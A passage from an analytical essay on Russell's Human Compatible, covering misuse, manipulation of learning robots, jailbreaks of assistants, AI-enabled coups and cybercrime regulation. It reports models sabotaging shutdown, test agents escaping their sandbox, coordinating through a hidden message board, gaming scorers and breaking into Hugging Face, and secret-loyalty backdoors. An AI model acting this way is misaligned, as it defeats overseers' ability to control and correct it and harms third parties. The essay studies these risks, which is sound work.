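Ordinary morality deals with this by separating harm from failure to help. Most people think Harriet may eat dinner while others go hungry, but may not steal their food. Robbie could likewise give full weight to any harm he would cause and a small weight to the good he could do elsewhere. Russell doesn't propose this, and it fits awkwardly with his view that machines should be judged by their consequences, although he accepts moral rules that lead to good results. It also brings back the problem of Robbie walking past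 someone having a heart attack, since he didn't cause it. Designers would have to add a duty to rescue people nearby and decide how far it extends.

The market would still favor robots that are loyal to their owners. Few customers would pay extra for a robot that sometimes put strangers first, and people whose plans would hurt someone have the strongest reason to want complete loyalty.

### When several people have a reason to lie

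A robot's only owner benefits from being honest with it, because it uses whatever it learns to help her. When a robot serves several people, one of them can benefit from exaggerating. Suppose a robot called Robbie controls the temperature in an office where Alice likes 18 degrees and Bob likes 22. Robbie watches what each of them chooses on the thermostat, then sets it to the average. If both are honest, the average is 20. If Bob chooses 26 instead, the average is 22, which is what he wants. Alice can respond by choosing 10, which brings the average down to 18.

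*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, examines this problem for robots that learn by watching several people. It applies a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose people care much more about what the robot will do later than about the actions it is watching. Then a fixed rule for combining their preferences can give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if it lets one person decide or limits the robot to two possible outcomes. Under any other rule, someone may gain by misleading the robot.

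In a simulation, two people moved around a small grid, and the robot inferred a single reward from their combined behavior. The second person's best strategy was to act honestly when their preferences were similar, but she did better by faking her preferences when the two wanted very different things.

In a follow-up that December, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that, for a common family of learning methods, a computer can quickly calculate the most effective deception. A designer therefore can't rely on manipulation being too difficult. Their real-world example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters got it to mix racist comments into its posts by feeding it unusually large amounts of extreme material.

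Both papers offer the same partial solution, which is to learn from actions that matter to the people performing them. Suppose Bob has to work at whatever temperature he chooses for as many days as Robbie will later control the thermostat, and that his discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 22 degrees. If he chooses $x$ and Alice honestly chooses 18, his total discomfort is proportional to

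$$(x-22)^2+\left(\frac{18+x}{2}-22\right)^2.$$

This is lowest at $x=22.8$, so he exaggerates by less than one degree instead of four. Fickinger and colleagues proved that people have no reason to lie if their own actions matter enough to them compared with the robot's and their preferences aren't too finely graded. In a simple vote among three people with three options, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to lie, but only a ninth do if voting for an option benefits the voter as much as having it win.

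This is a real result, but it offers little protection against a bad owner. A thief who hopes that Robbie will help him steal a fortune can behave well for months first. The incentive to lie also grows as machines become more useful, because people do less for themselves and depend more on what the machine decides. If an owner is honest about a cruel preference, Robbie can recognize it as cruel and ignore it, which gives the owner a reason to stop being honest.

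The same problem affects chatbots, which companies train on people's ratings of their answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. The paper proves that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that a single dishonest rater can do unlimited damage in the worst case. It also proves that making a method strategyproof can worsen its results. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves only $1/k$ of the best possible result for the group.

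### Refusals in today's assistants

The companies that make chatbots have avoided some of these problems by not building loyal AI. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the company's rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products with its models, then those of users. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that use Claude in their products, then users. Each document also contains absolute prohibitions. For example, no instruction can authorize Claude to help make biological weapons or help someone seize extreme and illegitimate power. In most other cases, Claude should use its own judgment and consider harm to people outside the conversation.

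If Harriet asked one of these assistants to sabotage the secretary-general's plane, it should refuse, but it will not abandon her to help someone in greater need. The companies have therefore settled on something close to the distinction between causing harm and failing to help. This avoids the Somalia problem without a general formula for weighing everyone's interests.

Russell doubted that rules could restrain a machine loyal to an unscrupulous owner. His argument doesn't apply directly to an assistant trained to refuse harmful requests. A loyal Robbie wants to delay the plane and treats the law as an obstacle, whereas developers train the assistant not to want to help with such requests. This resembles Russell's own advice about tax avoidance, which was to make sure that the taxpayer wants to pay.

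The doubt is better founded when a rule conflicts with behavior that training has encouraged. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and others in which language models were given a series of tasks and warned that the computer would shut down partway through. Several leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to continue. Putting an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other instructions, made most models more likely to resist. So ranking instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the ranking. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority in the machine's utility, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh them.

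When refusals fail, though, it is often because the user, rather than the machine, has found the loophole. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. They told Claude that it was working for a security company on defensive tests, and they split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless separately. As in the example of Harriet's imaginary garden, Claude's training to refuse cyberattacks didn't help much when Claude didn't recognize that it was taking part in one.

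Extra filters help. In early 2025 Anthropic tested software that screens both the questions a model receives and the answers it gives. Across 10,000 attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden answers, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. But in a public contest that Anthropic ran soon afterward, four participants got past all eight stages. A determined user can also keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. A company can reduce this risk by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but only while they use its own service.

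Today's assistants support part of Russell's argument. Refusals stop many people who ask openly for help with something harmful, and they make misuse slower and riskier for others. They don't reliably stop someone who lies about the purpose of a request, and people who run a model on their own computers can often remove the refusals with further training.

The rankings also require great trust in whoever is at the top. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should refuse to help even Anthropic seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so its leaders, or a government that took over the company, could remove that refusal from the next version.

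## People who would not use the safe design: the Dr. Evil argument

A selfish or cruel owner causes trouble even when the machine follows Russell's design. In the "Misuse" section of *Human Compatible* (p. 253), Russell considers people who would not use the design at all. His example is Dr. Evil, who plots world domination in a secret underground bunker and would find regulation intolerable. Russell thinks the bigger danger is that the scheme will fail, not that it will succeed.

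### The argument on page 253

Russell's reasoning takes up only a few sentences, and it has four steps:

1. A proof that a design is beneficial covers only machines that follow the design.
2. Criminals, terrorists and rogue nations have an incentive to get round any limits on design, so that they can use machines to control weapons or to plan and commit crimes.
3. Their systems will be poorly designed, and some will have evil objectives and access to weapons.
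4. The main danger is therefore that their schemes will fail because they lose control of their machines.

Russell doesn't state the first step on this page, but he has just imagined regulators who let companies sell software only if it follows a template with a proof of safety. That proof doesn't help with software that somebody wrote in secret. The second step is hard to dispute. Russell adds that evasion is not an argument against regulation, since people also break the laws against murder.

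The last step relies on the earlier chapters. Suppose Dr. Evil tells a very capable machine to make sure that no government can ever oppose him. He is using the standard model, with a fixed objective that leaves out most of what he cares about, possibly including his own survival. If he changes his mind, the machine has a reason to stop him from switching it off. Russell had already warned on page 246 that "Bondian villains" might release superintelligences that humanity has no defense against.

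Someone who won't use the safe design poses a different problem from a bad owner whose machine follows the rules. A better way of weighing other people's interests could protect Harriet's neighbor from Harriet, but it wouldn't affect Dr. Evil, who would never install it. Perfect enforcement would stop Dr. Evil, but Harriet could still misuse her robot if the approved templates allowed loyal AI. Russell discusses the bad owner in chapter 9, and in chapter 10 he gives evasion as the reason misuse remains a problem.

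Dr. Evil might want to keep part of the design, though, because a machine that asks his permission, learns what he wants and lets him switch it off would suit him. He would remove only the part that makes it consider other people's interests. So as researchers get better at making machines defer to people, he has less reason to settle for a machine he can't control.

### Borrowed machines

Most of the best-documented bad actors of 2025 and 2026 didn't design their own AI. The criminal who extorted money from 17 organizations in 2025 used Claude Code, a commercial product. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) uses that case to argue that safeguards against misuse are mostly reactive, since filters catch known kinds of abuse and companies ban accounts after the damage is done.

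Others steal access or download a model. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec found an agent meant to use hijacked models to carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. Attackers usually hijack a model by using someone else's account, so the victim pays for the usage. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* describes an operator known as "knaithe", who connected a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to an openly available agent program.

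In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs explained that the leading companies can put filters on their models' hacking abilities, but nobody can do that for models that people run themselves, and "the copies already downloaded never will" have filters.

Russell's phrase "poorly designed" could mean that a system is dangerous to other people or that its owner can't control it. A model altered to never refuse a request is more dangerous to others than the original, but it may obey its owner better. Dr. Evil's scheme would fail in the way Russell describes only if he couldn't control his system.

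Some evidence suggests that harmful training makes a model worse in both ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

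So a criminal who trains a model to hurt strangers may end up with a model that is also hostile to the criminal. This supports Russell's remark that evil objectives make the danger worse. But the experiment mostly measured what the model said, and a model that gives alarming answers in a fifth of cases is very different from one that escapes. A criminal can also avoid the problem by using the model without retraining it and lying to it about the purpose of the work.

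### Whether attackers kept control

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public database of cyberattacks in which the attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI. By 17 November 2026 it contained 289 cases. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did attack work, semi-autonomously or on its own |
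|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The share of attacks that criminals handed over to AI rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. Criminals can hand over this work without losing control of it. An attacker who leaves an agent running overnight still gets what they wanted if it robs the intended company. The database records who directed the work, not whether an agent disobeyed. It also includes only attacks that somebody noticed and published, and criminals whose agents ran out of control would have little reason to tell anyone.

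More detailed accounts mostly describe attackers who stayed in charge. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign that the company linked to the Chinese government in 2025, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ten-hour intrusion in which the attacker ran several leading AI agents in parallel and had them share information through files.

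An unreliable agent, such as one that invents a password, can make an attacker's scheme fail. That failure usually only wastes the attacker's time, whereas Russell was worried about a machine that nobody could stop. When people misuse such agents, the damage comes from schemes that work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about much larger disasters in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They write that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

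### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents got out of control, but no villain was involved. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company ran the agents in isolated environments and turned off some safeguards to see what the agents could do. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a technical report, OpenAI described the agents' actions as unintended.

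The behavior had begun in May. An agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared software store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a test but let it continue. In July, agents reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and got in partly by using login details that people had left exposed online. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

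The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning most often showed that they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

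Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Earlier training had also rewarded cheating. For example, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a hidden program, and the agent found a way to copy the original and received full credit. This is the robot vacuum cleaner's mistake in a much more capable machine.

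People disagree about what went wrong. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, blames governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stresses that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, counts the break-in as documented evidence of a loss of control. These explanations are compatible, because managers who had stopped the test in June might have prevented an attack that the agents' training made likely.

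Scientific American reported that in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. Some of those agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior. The institute had also given the agents internet access and turned off safety filters, and it had no dedicated system for monitoring the tests live.

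The break-in supports Russell's more general view that people can lose control of capable machines even when no one intends harm. It also makes his claim about villains more plausible. If a company with a security team and a harmless purpose can go days without noticing what its agents are doing, Dr. Evil may well do worse, especially since he can't ask outsiders for help.

But no one at OpenAI was carrying out an evil scheme, so the incident can't show how often such schemes fail. The loss of control was also temporary. Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder, and OpenAI could still shut the models down once it understood what had happened. In tests with OpenAI's ChatGPT setup, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

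OpenAI expects attackers to copy the method and use groups of agents like these deliberately. If they succeed, criminals will be able to control behavior that happened by accident in July 2026.

### Schemes that succeed and last

The most serious challenge to Russell's claim concerns people who already have power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Coups have always required many people to cooperate or at least stand aside. Plotters with enough capable machines could do without the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

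A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI company might keep its best model to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers, while their opponents had nothing comparable. Someone inside the company might also give its models a secret loyalty, so that they served customers normally but helped one person take power when they could. If those models helped build later ones, they could pass the loyalty on, and the armed forces might eventually buy systems that contained it.

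These plotters would be using the best systems in the world, not a badly built machine in a bunker, and might even have helped write the safety rules. Their power could also last. A dictator usually has to keep generals, police and taxpayers reasonably satisfied, because they can turn against the regime. A ruler whose army and economy run on obedient machines has much less need to compromise.

The Forethought report is an argument about future systems, and nobody has carried out such a coup. It also assumes that the machines will do what the plotters want. People attempting a coup would have to give AI systems a great deal of power quickly, and they could hardly let many others check those systems without revealing the plot. This would give a machine with aims of its own a very good opportunity to pursue them.

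The disagreement between Russell and the Forethought researchers depends largely on whether anyone has solved the problem of control by the time of the plot. If nobody has, plotters who rely on superintelligent machines may lose control of them, as Russell expects. If somebody has, the machines will obey, and the plot is more likely to succeed. Success in Russell's own research could therefore make his prediction about Dr. Evil less accurate.

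### Criminals and states in the 2023 taxonomy

On page 253, Russell groups criminals, terrorists and rogue nations as people with the same incentive. Four years later, Critch and Russell separated them in a taxonomy that sorts large-scale harms from AI by yes-or-no questions about its creators, starting with whether a single group is accountable for the technology and ending with whether that group acts for a state.

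| Type | Who creates the AI behind the harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | Many creators, none of whom is mainly accountable |
| 2 | Creators who expected it to have no major effect |
| 3 | Creators who expected a large effect but no substantial risk |
| 4 | Creators who expected a risk of harm and went ahead without intending it |
| 5 | Criminals who intended harm |
| 6 | States that intended harm |

Critch and Russell no longer suggest that evil schemes will mostly fail. Their examples of criminal misuse start with well-designed products. Someone could adapt a delivery drone program to carry explosives, or alter a therapy program to cause psychological trauma. They also list the misuse of otherwise "aligned" systems as a source of large-scale risk, and write that the book's model of one human and one machine isn't enough.

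They propose a technical defense against criminals. Suppose a company wants to release a program that describes pictures but refuses to describe people, so that nobody can use it to follow a target. The company can add a second program that checks each picture first, but a hacker could take the software apart and run the describing part without the check. The company would therefore scramble the code so that it gives the same answers but nobody can separate its parts. Cryptographers have a theoretically grounded method for this, called indistinguishability obfuscation, but in 2023 it was far too slow for practical use. It would also protect only the released product, so a criminal could still build or find another program.

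Critch and Russell think such defenses could also hinder states without strong AI laboratories. For more capable states, they suggest that computer scientists could refuse to work on autonomous weapons, or develop AI that helps countries negotiate treaties and share control of powerful systems, which they admit may be a long shot. Their discussion is more candid than the book's, which refers to "rogue nations" and so leaves out most of the countries able to build the most dangerous systems.

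The taxonomy has trouble classifying crimes committed with someone else's AI system. Its questions are about what the creators intended, and Anthropic didn't intend Claude Code to extort money from hospitals. Read strictly, the questions would put that crime among the harms that creators cause by accident or indifference, although a criminal planned it. The Hugging Face break-in fits better because it resembles the second type, which includes leaks from laboratories, though it was much smaller than the harms the taxonomy was meant to cover.

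### Governments as misusers and police

The book has the same difficulty with states. In chapter 4, the most capable misusers are governments, which run the Stasi and its successors, score citizens for patriotism and compete to build autonomous weapons. Russell names the United States, China and Russia among the countries competing to build these weapons. In chapter 10, he describes misuse as "a very serious policing problem", and the solution requires the same governments to cooperate.

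On page 249, Russell writes that in far too many countries, government is simply a way for one group to impose its will on others. He estimates that even elections give a government only about one byte every few years of information about what people want. But he doesn't apply these doubts four pages later, where the only states he treats as lawbreakers are rogue nations.

On page 250, Russell comes closest to explaining why governments would cooperate. He writes that the companies, researchers and governments with most of the influence over AI don't have identical interests, but all want to keep control of AI systems as they become more powerful. This is a good reason to expect them to agree on preventing loss of control, but not on preventing misuse, since a government that reads its citizens' messages also wants to keep control of the software it uses to do so.

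A police force can investigate Dr. Evil because it is stronger than he is and doesn't share his aims. Neither condition is guaranteed when the misuser is a powerful state. Courts, elections and a free press can restrain a government, and other countries can put pressure on it, but on page 253 Russell discusses none of these as a check on misuse by states.

### Russell's best reply

Russell could answer that he was comparing dangers, not predicting how most crimes would end. Let $p_s$ be the chance that a scheme succeeds and $H_s$ the harm if it does, and let $p_c$ and $H_c$ be the chance and the harm of losing control. His claim is that

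$$p_c H_c > p_s H_s,$$

which can be true even if schemes usually succeed. Suppose an extortion scheme has a 60% chance of success, which would do 100 units of harm, and a 5% chance of getting out of control and doing 200. Success then accounts for 60 units of expected harm and loss of control for only 10. Now suppose that a plot to take over a country with superintelligent AI has the same chances, but success would do 1,000 units of harm and loss of control, which might kill everyone, would do 100,000. Success accounts for 600 units and loss of control for 5,000.

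On this reading, the hacking cases of 2025 and 2026 don't refute Russell, because the machines weren't powerful enough for a loss of control to be catastrophic. The coup report remains a problem for him. If a dictatorship could spread over the whole world and last forever, its harm might be 50,000 units instead of 1,000. Success would then account for 30,000 units of expected harm, six times as much as loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent loss of humanity's influence over its future as an existential outcome even if people survive and prosper.

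Russell could add that bad actors will find it hard to keep control of their AI agents. An attacker who checks every step is slower than one who lets the agents work alone, so competition pushes attackers to give up supervision. The rising share of attacks that AI carries out is consistent with this. Attackers also have to hide, which makes it harder to test their systems or get advice. But this applies much more to a gang than to a government, which can test its weapons openly and hire the best engineers.

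Russell could defend the role he gives to governments in a similar way. A government that spies on its own citizens still doesn't want terrorists, or a rival's careless laboratory, to release a machine that nobody can stop. On page 254 he calls creating such a program a suicidal act, comparable to creating pandemic organisms. Governments can agree to prevent this without trusting each other's intentions, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping their own. An agreement against uncontrollable machines would likewise leave each government free to use controllable ones against its own people.

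## Policing unsafe systems, from software templates to checks in hardware

On pages 249 to 254 of *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes rules for companies that want to sell AI, and a police campaign against people who ignore the rules. He admits that nobody could yet write the most important rule. By 2023 he doubted that governments could control the spread of software and suggested controlling the chips that run it instead.

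### Templates, proofs and an app store

Russell writes that by 2019 the World Economic Forum had identified nearly three hundred efforts to develop ethical principles for AI. But he knew of no recommendation that a government could put into practice for keeping control of AI. A law requiring AI systems to be "safe and controllable" would have no force, because the words had no precise meaning and engineers had no accepted method for achieving either (p. 251). Neither a company nor a court could tell whether a system complied with such a law.

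Russell imagines that, a few years later, researchers have shown in theory and in useful products that provably beneficial AI works. Regulators could then publish design templates for different kinds of software. A company would have to follow one before selling a program or connecting it to the internet, much as developers must pass Apple's tests before selling through its App Store. A company with a better design could propose a new template, along with a proof that it met the requirements.

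For example, a template for household assistants might require the program to ask permission before spending money whenever it is unsure what its owner wants. Regulators would check the proof once, and then only check that each product followed the template. Russell also wants ways to report problems and update faulty software, professional codes of conduct, and university courses that teach the theorems.

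He expected the software industry to resist. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and works before they sell it, whereas the rules for software were "the empty set" (p. 252). He hoped it wouldn't take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to change this.

Legislators have been much more willing to require reports of problems than to require the proofs. Since January 2026 California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty. The act also requires checks before AI is sold for sensitive uses such as hiring, but these rely on testing and documentation rather than proofs, and the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027. Professional standards have had less success. American examiners introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after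 81 people had taken it.

The comparison with the App Store also depends on Apple's control over what iPhones run, which Russell doesn't mention. An ordinary iPhone won't run software that Apple hasn't approved, so Apple can enforce its tests. Most personal computers will run almost anything, so a template would bind companies that sell openly but not someone working in a secret bunker.

### Russell's advice to the Senate

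The template still didn't exist four years later. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee that July, Russell compared AI with nuclear power, where regulators can require a standard reactor design. He wrote that existing methods of making chatbots safe, by contrast, "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently." In a footnote, he added that assistance games, his own proposal, were also far from developed enough to serve as a required template.

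He therefore suggested rules that don't depend on a definition of safety. If a system copied itself, broke into other computers or defamed real people, its provider would have to withdraw it immediately and might have to pay a fine. Providers would also need a reliable way to shut down a system and all its copies. He wanted governments to license providers and to register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He argued that this need not be a heavy burden, since about 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year even though each needs about ten permits.

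A rule about withdrawal is practical because a regulator only has to observe what a system does, but somebody may already have suffered by then. Russell went further that December in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), for a Senate forum on AI, arguing that developers should have to prove before release that their systems won't cross such red lines.

Taken literally, the December rule would have kept every leading chatbot off the market, because no developer could prove that its model would never defame anyone. Russell had already accepted this consequence in July, when he wrote that providers must show that their systems meet the criteria and added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

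### What a proof of safety would contain

Russell and sixteen co-authors described such proofs in more detail the next year in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). Their approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and the specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or each action it proposes, against both and produces a certificate that others can check.

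One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. Its world model relates DNA sequences to the diseases and poisons they could produce, and its specification sets the highest acceptable risk. The verifier rejects any order whose risk it cannot show to be below that limit. The AI that designed the sequence can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier examines only the order.

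This check could protect against misuse far better than a safe chatbot would, because it is in equipment that terrorists need whichever AI they use. A terrorist might use a stolen model with no safeguards and lie about the purpose of the work, but the DNA machine would still reject the order. The check works only if biologists can recognize dangerous sequences and no older machine without the check is available.

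A certificate is also only as good as the world model behind it. Suppose the model has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step. If a proof covers $n$ steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that people should expect the system to stay safe in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step, a proof covering 10,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% chance of no errors. Raising this to 99% requires a model that is wrong no more than about once in a million steps.

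Writing the specification may be harder still. A shopkeeper who is owed 5,000 dollars and a blackmailer who wants 5,000 dollars could send almost the same letter. The verifier would need to know who owes money to whom to decide which letter to allow. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this kind of difficulty in specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. A simpler measure of harm might work until a capable system started optimizing against it, as Goodhart's law predicts.

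Large neural networks are also very difficult to verify directly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, which allows up to $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, combinations. Their method avoided checking most of these, but large language models have billions of adjustable numbers and take far less orderly inputs.

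AI systems have since become much better at writing computer-checked proofs, as Dalrymple and colleagues hoped, so proving things is less of an obstacle. But proving that "this assistant won't help a criminal" would first require an exact statement of that claim, which a mathematical theorem already has.

The argument for seeking guarantees is that testing is weak. OpenAI and outside experts examined the model behind ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders don't usually face opponents searching for weaknesses, as AI developers do, so guarantees are both more necessary and harder to provide for AI.

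Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that if an AI can carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is a reasonable answer for loss of control but a weaker one for misuse, because an extortionist doesn't need an accurate model of the economy and can try another victim when a plan fails.

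### The cost of cybercrime

Even with a perfect template, police would have to deal with people who evade it, and Russell writes that "we are losing the battle against malware and cybercrime" (p. 253). He cites a report of more than two billion victims and an annual cost of around 600 billion dollars.

The cost matches Lewis's estimate in *Economic Impact of Cybercrime* (2018), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the security company McAfee. The estimate was nearly 1% of the world's economic output and was up from $445 billion in 2014. But SiliconANGLE's *McAfee* (2018) warned that the report calculated its total somewhat loosely. A large part of the sum was stolen intellectual property, such as product designs, and the loss from a stolen design is hard to estimate when the company still has the original.

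The FBI instead adds up the losses that victims report. These came to 20.877 billion dollars in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI's figure covers mostly American victims who filed a complaint, while the earlier estimate was for the whole world, so the difference between them doesn't mean that cybercrime has shrunk since the book. The FBI's figure is also too low. Security Point Break (2026) notes that reported ransomware losses of 32.3 million dollars often leave out the cost of lost business and repairs.

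The FBI also counted AI-related scams for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and losses of almost $893 million. That is about 4% of the total and roughly $40,000 per complaint, about twice the average for all complaints. Many victims can't tell whether a criminal used AI, so the true share could be much higher.

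About 85% of all reported losses came from fraud, in which criminals mostly deceive people into handing over money. This limits what Russell's templates could do, since a fraudster can use a safe program to write a convincing letter. Ordinary policing sometimes works better than Russell suggests. In 2025, an FBI team that contacts banks about suspicious transfers dealt with attempted thefts worth $1.16 billion and froze $679 million of that money.

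### Expanding the Budapest Convention

Russell's "good first step" against malicious AI is a coordinated international campaign against cybercrime, including an expansion of the Budapest Convention (pp. 253–254). This Council of Europe treaty requires countries to outlaw offenses such as breaking into computers, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help one another with investigations. Each country must also keep a contact available at all hours.

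According to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime opened for signature in 2001 and came into force in 2004, and the United States became the first party from outside the Council in 2006. The number of parties rose from 66 at the end of 2021 to 82 in May 2026, when Papua New Guinea joined. CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026) reported that another 13 countries had invitations to join at that time. Russia and China have not joined.

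Expanding the Cybercrime Convention's powers has been slower. A first protocol, from 2003, deals with racist and xenophobic material. A second, opened for signature in 2022, would let police in one country ask an internet company in another directly for a subscriber's details, and also covers emergencies and joint investigations. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories but only four ratifications, by Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. The protocol needs five to come into force. The Council says only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or court decision.

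National laws are also uneven. By the end of 2025, only 54% of states had most of the specific legal powers needed to collect electronic evidence, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. A country can therefore outlaw hacking but be unable to make a company preserve the records that would identify the hacker.

The convention doesn't mention AI, but its Article 6 requires countries to outlaw making or distributing programs designed primarily for computer crime. This could cover a model trained specifically to break into computers, but not a general-purpose model that happened to be good at it, or a reckless experiment by someone who intended no crime. Russell doesn't claim otherwise, since he wants the campaign mainly as a model for later efforts to prevent uncontrolled AI. The contact network shows how such efforts might work, since a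 government that found a dangerous program on foreign servers could within hours reach someone with the power to stop it.

### The United Nations convention

Russia began the push for the more ambitious treaty, a United Nations convention on cybercrime. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, Russia originally wanted the text to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but the final version concentrates on crimes such as hacking and fraud.

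The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. In October 2025, 71 states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi, according to the United Nations. Britain, China and Russia signed, but the United States declined, The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries* reported. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 the convention had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs.

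The main objection to the convention is that governments could use it against their opponents. It lets a state ask others for electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if nobody used a computer to commit it. If a country punishes criticism of its president with five years in prison, it could ask another state for a critic's messages. Other governments may refuse a request they believe is politically motivated, but a friendly government might comply. Anjum (2025), in *Dispatch from Hanoi*, reported that civil society groups and technology companies had raised concerns about online freedom.

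States can also exempt themselves from parts of the treaty. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Qatar doesn't consider itself bound by Articles 14 to 16, which cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Russia plans to ratify with its own reservations.

Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention, some of which concern AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to outlaw using AI to intentionally spread false information. The proposal could also make companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism, public disorder and statements about history, and would extend electronic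 surveillance.

The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged caution. Britain wants countries to show first that no existing agreement, including the convention, covers the problem. This is a sensible test, because using a language model to write fraudulent letters is still fraud. Anjum and Abdalla agree that using AI doesn't automatically make an act a new kind of crime.

The dispute shows why a global campaign against cybercrime is harder to organize than Russell suggests, because some participating governments would count political criticism among the crimes they want help fighting.

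### Good AI against bad AI

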